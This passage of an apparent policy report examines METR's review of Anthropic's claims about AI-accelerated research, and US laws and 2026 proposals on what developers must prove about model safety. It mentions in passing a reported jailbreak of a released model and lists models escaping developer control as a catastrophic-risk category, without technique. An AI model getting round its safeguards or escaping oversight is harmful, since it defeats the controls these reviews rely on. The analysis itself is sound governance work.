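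METR reviewed this part too. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it, but redacted nothing. Reviewers who see only the internal report can check whether its argument makes sense, but they have to trust that Anthropic described its evidence accurately.

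### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much better access for another part of the August report, on the danger that AI will greatly accelerate AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this danger, though METR agreed with the conclusion for other reasons. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. By August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show further progress.

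Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews. They also received data including training metrics, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

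*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, so it depended on Anthropic's records and staff. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work.

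In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is a composite score that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

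The result is sensitive to the earlier rate. If the score rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio is 1.9. If Anthropic's models had really been improving by 13.6 points a year before then, the same recent progress would give a ratio of 1.4. METR acknowledged that an unusually slow earlier period could have inflated its estimate.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share.

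In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how this figure could fit with overall progress that is only twice as fast. Her simple model assumes that labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to better algorithms, so making algorithms improve three times as fast with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. She estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress requires 4 to 9 times as much labour at first, and perhaps 10 times later, as good ideas become harder to find. The agreement with the polls is only mildly reassuring, because slightly different assumptions would give a very different answer.

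METR's private access improved the public evidence. Mowshowitz points out that data from the released models alone could fit a single jump in ability, with no lasting change in the pace of improvement. METR also published data points for unreleased models, which made a lasting change more plausible.

### Seven questions about the August report

The claim at issue was unusually precise. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is met when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. People can at least try to measure this, unlike "safe enough". But Anthropic sets the threshold itself, and had changed it since the February report.

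According to Brinsa, the public version of the August report put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just under two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If the error in such an estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, an estimate of 1.97 leaves a 46 percent chance that the true figure is above two. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would reduce that chance. The public statement was defensible if Anthropic needed only a best guess, but it concealed how close the estimate was to two.

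METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

The evidence was so evenly balanced that the outcome would have depended on who had the burden of proof. Anthropic would have failed if it had needed to prove that it was below the threshold, and a regulator would have failed if it had needed to prove the opposite. Even METR's later interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, includes values below and above two. The policy is more cautious about the cause of a speed-up, since AI only has to be a plausible cause.

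METR could consider any relevant evidence, but most readers cannot check what it considered. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR could disclose that a finding depended on redacted material but not what the material was.

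A committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions in November. White (2026) replied for Anthropic in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company could not supply the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Drug companies also have trade secrets, but they must show their trial data to the FDA, whereas the only outsiders who saw the evidence in this case had Anthropic's permission.

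METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic itself decided whether it had reached the threshold. Cotra reports that the week METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra had not seen the unredacted report, but based on the public version, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

The review was published on 5 November, when the models were already in use and nearly four months after mid-July, the date of the models METR discussed. If progress is twice as fast as before, those months contain more than seven months of progress at the earlier rate. Anthropic's staff can also use a new model long before the public hears of it, so a review tied to public releases would come even later.

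If METR had found the evidence inadequate, it could not have made Anthropic stop or change anything. It had found the evidence in the February report inadequate, and the consequence was a published criticism. METR acknowledges that even criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

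## What American law and the 2026 proposals would have AI developers prove

Anthropic showed METR its evidence voluntarily. Three states have passed laws that make some disclosure compulsory, but none requires a developer to prove that a model is safe. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's will take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law takes effect the same day, but its main duties do not begin until 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

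### What the state laws require

The three laws share most of their wording. Their heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a scale that only a handful of models reach. The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The risk counts only if it involves the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

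The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, and how it uses outside assessors. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

The law sets no threshold for dangerous abilities, no minimum amount of testing and no result that would block a release. A developer could comply by running an uplift trial with 1,200 people or with ten, as long as the trial matched the framework.

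In effect, a developer has to show that it did what it said it would do. Suppose it promises in its framework to add a content filter to any model that scores above 80 percent on a set of virology questions. A new model scores 85 percent, and the developer adds a filter that misses half of all dangerous requests. If the framework set no minimum standard for the filter, the developer has kept its promise. It could also raise the threshold to 90 percent, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

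Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, so the state has the burden of proof. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the limit at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as does Illinois. None of these laws specifies how certain the court must be that a developer broke the rules. The usual civil standard, a preponderance of the evidence, would probably apply.

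California's law has clearer rules for proving retaliation against a safety employee who reports a danger than for proving that safety tests were good. In a retaliation case, the employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence that illegal retaliation contributed to the punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing even if the employee had not reported the danger.

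Illinois adds an annual independent audit from 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor has a right to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer and auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings.

However, the auditor's job is to report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law. In the virology example, the auditor would check whether the developer had added the promised filter, but would not have to find out how many dangerous requests the filter missed.

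### Does any state require adequate safeguards?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. ARI thinks this is the main gap in American AI law.

ARI is right about the three state laws, though two of their provisions are near exceptions. A framework must describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before releasing a model, but the developer decides what counts as adequate.

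The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer announced that its safeguards made the risk very low, the state could sue, alleging that they did not, and a court would have to examine the safeguards. But the ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The laws do not specify which side must prove good faith. A developer can also reduce its exposure to such suits by claiming less.

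New York did pass a law requiring developers' safeguards to be adequate. The version enacted in December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". It barred developers from releasing a model that would create such a risk and let the attorney general ask a court to stop violations. Developers also had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, which would have given a court something to check.

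In March 2026 the governor signed an amendment that brought the law closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment dropped the ban on unreasonable risk and the duties to have appropriate safeguards and keep repeatable records. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

The original version would have been hard to enforce because the state would have had to prove that a risk was unreasonable, a term the law did not define. In negligence cases, courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a better filter costs $2 million a year and halves the chance of a disaster that would do $10 billion of damage. If the yearly chance without the filter is 1 in 1,000, the filter prevents $5 million of expected damage a year, and leaving it out looks unreasonable.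 If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the filter prevents only $50,000 a year. Current evidence about AI is often not good enough to show which case applies, and the state would then lose.

### A voluntary federal review

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". The order disclaims any authority to create licensing or permit requirements for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

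The executive order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that these agencies also set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer such models for review, which gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

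Formally, a developer has nothing to prove. The government measures one kind of ability, and a high score qualifies a model for review rather than failing it. The 30-day limit also restricts the evidence, because it may be long enough for automated hacking tests but is too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which took eight weeks.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the review framework. It did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It also would not disclose who had seen the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

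Most of the companies that had read the White House framework for testing AI models were large, and a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted it published, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). It was still unpublished in September, CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so the White House had given the public no criterion for judging whether a model should pass.

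The government has good reason to keep its tests secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on the answers, but it could still publish the criterion. For example, it might announce that a model needs extra safeguards if it can take over a typical company's network in at least 1 of every 100 attempts. A developer would then know, from the rule of three, that it needed about 300 independent attempts without a success to show with 95 percent confidence that its model was below the limit. It could run those attempts on its own test network before the government tested the model.

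### Restrictions without a published reason

The government also influenced releases outside the voluntary review. According to Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, the Commerce Department imposed export controls when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, which forced the company to disable it. The White House also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

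According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the controls barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone. The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that another private organisation had reported. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials, who had assured it that the model was safe. Cato says the government justified the controls with verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation. Fable later returned with stronger safeguards.

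Officials did not have to prove anything publicly, though they may have had good evidence that they could not reveal. The two companies had to satisfy the officials without knowing what would be enough. A bank that receives an immediate order can at least challenge it in court.

Cato warns that this much discretion invites political abuse. If nobody has defined "safe" or "dangerous", an administration can restrict the models of a company it dislikes and call it a safety decision. Cato thinks the danger of abuse is greater for AI than for most products because AI produces speech. It wants Congress to set narrow criteria tied to specific risks, require officials to publish their reasons, and give companies a way to appeal.

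### Approval before release

In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed drug-style approval for AI. Under such a system, the developer would have the burden of proof, and inconclusive evidence would keep a model off the market.

The comparison with drugs leaves open what the developer would have to prove. A claim that a model will not help anyone build a weapon is about safety, so drug law's broader safety test is a closer match than the "substantial evidence" it requires for effectiveness.

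Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about approval apply here, especially their point that an AI model changes too often for evidence about one version to cover the next. Cato also objects to drug-style approval, predicting that an AI agency would punish politically disfavoured companies, as it says the FDA could by ordering extra reviews of their drugs. But it considers the current informal system worse in some ways, because a formal agency at least has to give technical grounds tied to particular risks. Cato's objection is therefore partly an argument for a clear standard of proof, since a court can check whether a model exceeded a stated failure rate much more easily than whether an official's unease was justified.

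Two developers have published their own proposals for review before release. OpenAI's June blueprint would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate every frontier model before release, and developers would have to explain why any remaining risks were "appropriately managed". But as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the centre could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Unlike in drug law, missing evidence would therefore favour the developer.

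Khan also notes that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", and that there are no agreed methods for measuring some of the main risks, such as loss of control. OpenAI proposes that the centre develop these methods later with the companies it tests.

Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests. ARI's statement that no proposal requires adequate safety practices therefore seems too broad, although how much Anthropic's proposal would require depends on tests that haven't been written yet.

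### An industry body that writes the tests

Other proposals would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under a government agency's supervision. Thomas suggested this for AI in April 2026. Google proposed a version in June, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for one in July. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House was reviewing.

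In Thomas's design, a model would have to pass safety evaluations before anyone could use it, even inside the company that made it. The developer would have the burden of proof at this stage. The body's technical staff would write the tests, its governing board would approve them, and nothing would take effect without the supervising agency's consent. If examiners later suspected a violation, the developer could contest the finding before the board, then the agency and finally a federal court. Thomas does not specify how certain the examiners or the board would have to be.

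He would put a different burden on companies that offer models whose weights anyone can download. They could offer only versions that had passed the supervising agency's tests and were listed in its registry. They would also have to declare, under threat of a penalty, that they had not weakened the model's safeguards. These rules would help ensure that the test evidence applied to the version being offered, at least among companies that obey the law.

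Thomas favors an industry body mainly for its expertise. He estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, which Congress will not pay civil servants, and he expects industry to write technical rules faster than an agency would. He accepts that Congress could in theory give an ordinary regulator the same advantages.

The danger is that developers would write tests they knew they could pass. Like Amazon's rule, a requirement that a trial find no significant uplift can sound strict but be easy to pass if the trial has few participants.

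Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board and let the agency write its own rule if the industry's was inadequate. These protections would help only if the independent members and the agency's staff knew enough statistics to spot an inadequate rule.

### Supervision without a fixed test

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills proposes starting with supervision rather than a test. The law would forbid anyone to train a frontier model without submitting to supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview employees and observe meetings, as bank examiners do. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

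Under this system a developer would have to disclose a lot but would not have to prove its model safe in advance. Wills argues that fixed rules would soon be out of date, and that many of the worst risks are still speculative. Supervisors could first learn about these risks, then become stricter if the evidence became more worrying. He also points out that supervisors would see models that companies use internally and have not announced. METR's review suggests that such access matters.

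Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, supports supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work and where the goal is important enough to justify the risks of giving officials so much discretion. It concludes that frontier AI meets these conditions.

The drawbacks Wills lists include arbitrary decisions, supervisors who defer to industry, and companies that cannot tell how to comply. If two supervisors each thought there was a 10 percent chance that a new model could help a novice build a weapon, one might delay the release and the other might allow it, and the proposal would provide no basis for calling either decision wrong. Cato's warning applies more to this proposal than to any other, although supervision under a statute would be less open to abuse than the June restrictions. The 2026 rule on unsafe or unsound practices also narrowed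 bank supervisors' discretion, which Wills would like to copy.

### A government standard of adequacy

ARI's August 2026 plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would keep the published safety frameworks that state laws require but make them meet minimum federal standards. Each framework would cover five areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and AI that acts outside human control. For each area, the developer would have to explain how it tests for the risk and why those tests are sufficient.

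Government examiners would then check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private auditors might eventually help with the first check, but only the government could decide the second. In the virology example, an examiner could accept that the developer had installed the promised filter and still reject the framework because it allowed the filter to miss half of all dangerous requests.

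ARI's reason is that developers have weakened or worked around their own commitments and that no outside standard has stopped them. Under its plan, the standards could rise, but the public's margin of safety could never fall below an earlier level.

If an examiner and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to stop further development or release until they resolved the dispute. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, and even a low rate of examiner error could make an unnecessary halt likely. Suppose all 20 of a model's safeguards are adequate, and examiners have an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly disputing each one. The chance of at least one unnecessary halt is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

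The rule against lower margins could also lock in early mistakes. ARI would let a regulator loosen technical requirements when safety science advances, as the NRC did for cooling calculations in 1988, but the regulator would first have to show that the real margin had not shrunk. This may be impossible if nobody measured the original margin properly.

A more basic problem is that ARI does not define "adequate". It leaves that to a future regulator, which would draw on developers' practices, government analysis and independent research. The plan therefore specifies who decides and who bears the burden of proof, but not how good a safeguard must be.

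### Which proposals name a standard of proof

ARI's plan does set a standard of proof for emergencies. Senior officials could order a developer to stop work or withdraw a model at once. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court could uphold it only on "substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm".

ARI does not specify which meaning of "substantial evidence" it intends. The drug-law meaning would require well-controlled studies, which the government could rarely produce in three days. A court deciding whether to uphold a government order would more naturally use the lenient meaning from *Biestek*. An expert's testimony based on private data might then be enough, which would do little to ease Cato's concerns.

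The government would have to meet a much more demanding standard of proof. A laboratory trial might show that a model doubles a novice's chance of making a virus without showing that anyone is about to try. Such a model could be very dangerous without posing an "imminent" harm, so the government would have to rely on its ordinary standards to stop it, and those do not exist yet.

The other proposals mostly leave the degree of proof to someone else:

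| Proposal | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive | Degree of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-style approval | The developer cannot release the model | Depends on which drug-law test Congress copies |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer can release the model | None, because the evaluator cannot block a release |
| FINRA-style body | The model stays unreleased until it passes | Left to the body's rules |
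| Wills's supervision | The supervisor decides | Left to the supervisor's judgement |
| ARI's ordinary standards | Work stops until the dispute is over | Left to the regulator |
| ARI's emergency orders | The order ends | "Substantial evidence" |

If Congress created a federal regulator and required formal hearings without specifying a degree of proof, the Administrative Procedure Act's default, a preponderance of the evidence, would probably apply. The act would not automatically cover hearings held by a private industry body, so a law creating such a body should specify the degree of proof.

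A default of this kind does not specify what the developer or regulator has to prove. A developer might show that its filter more likely than not stops at least 95 percent of dangerous requests, but if the law requires only "adequate" safeguards, neither the developer nor a judge can tell whether 95 percent is enough.
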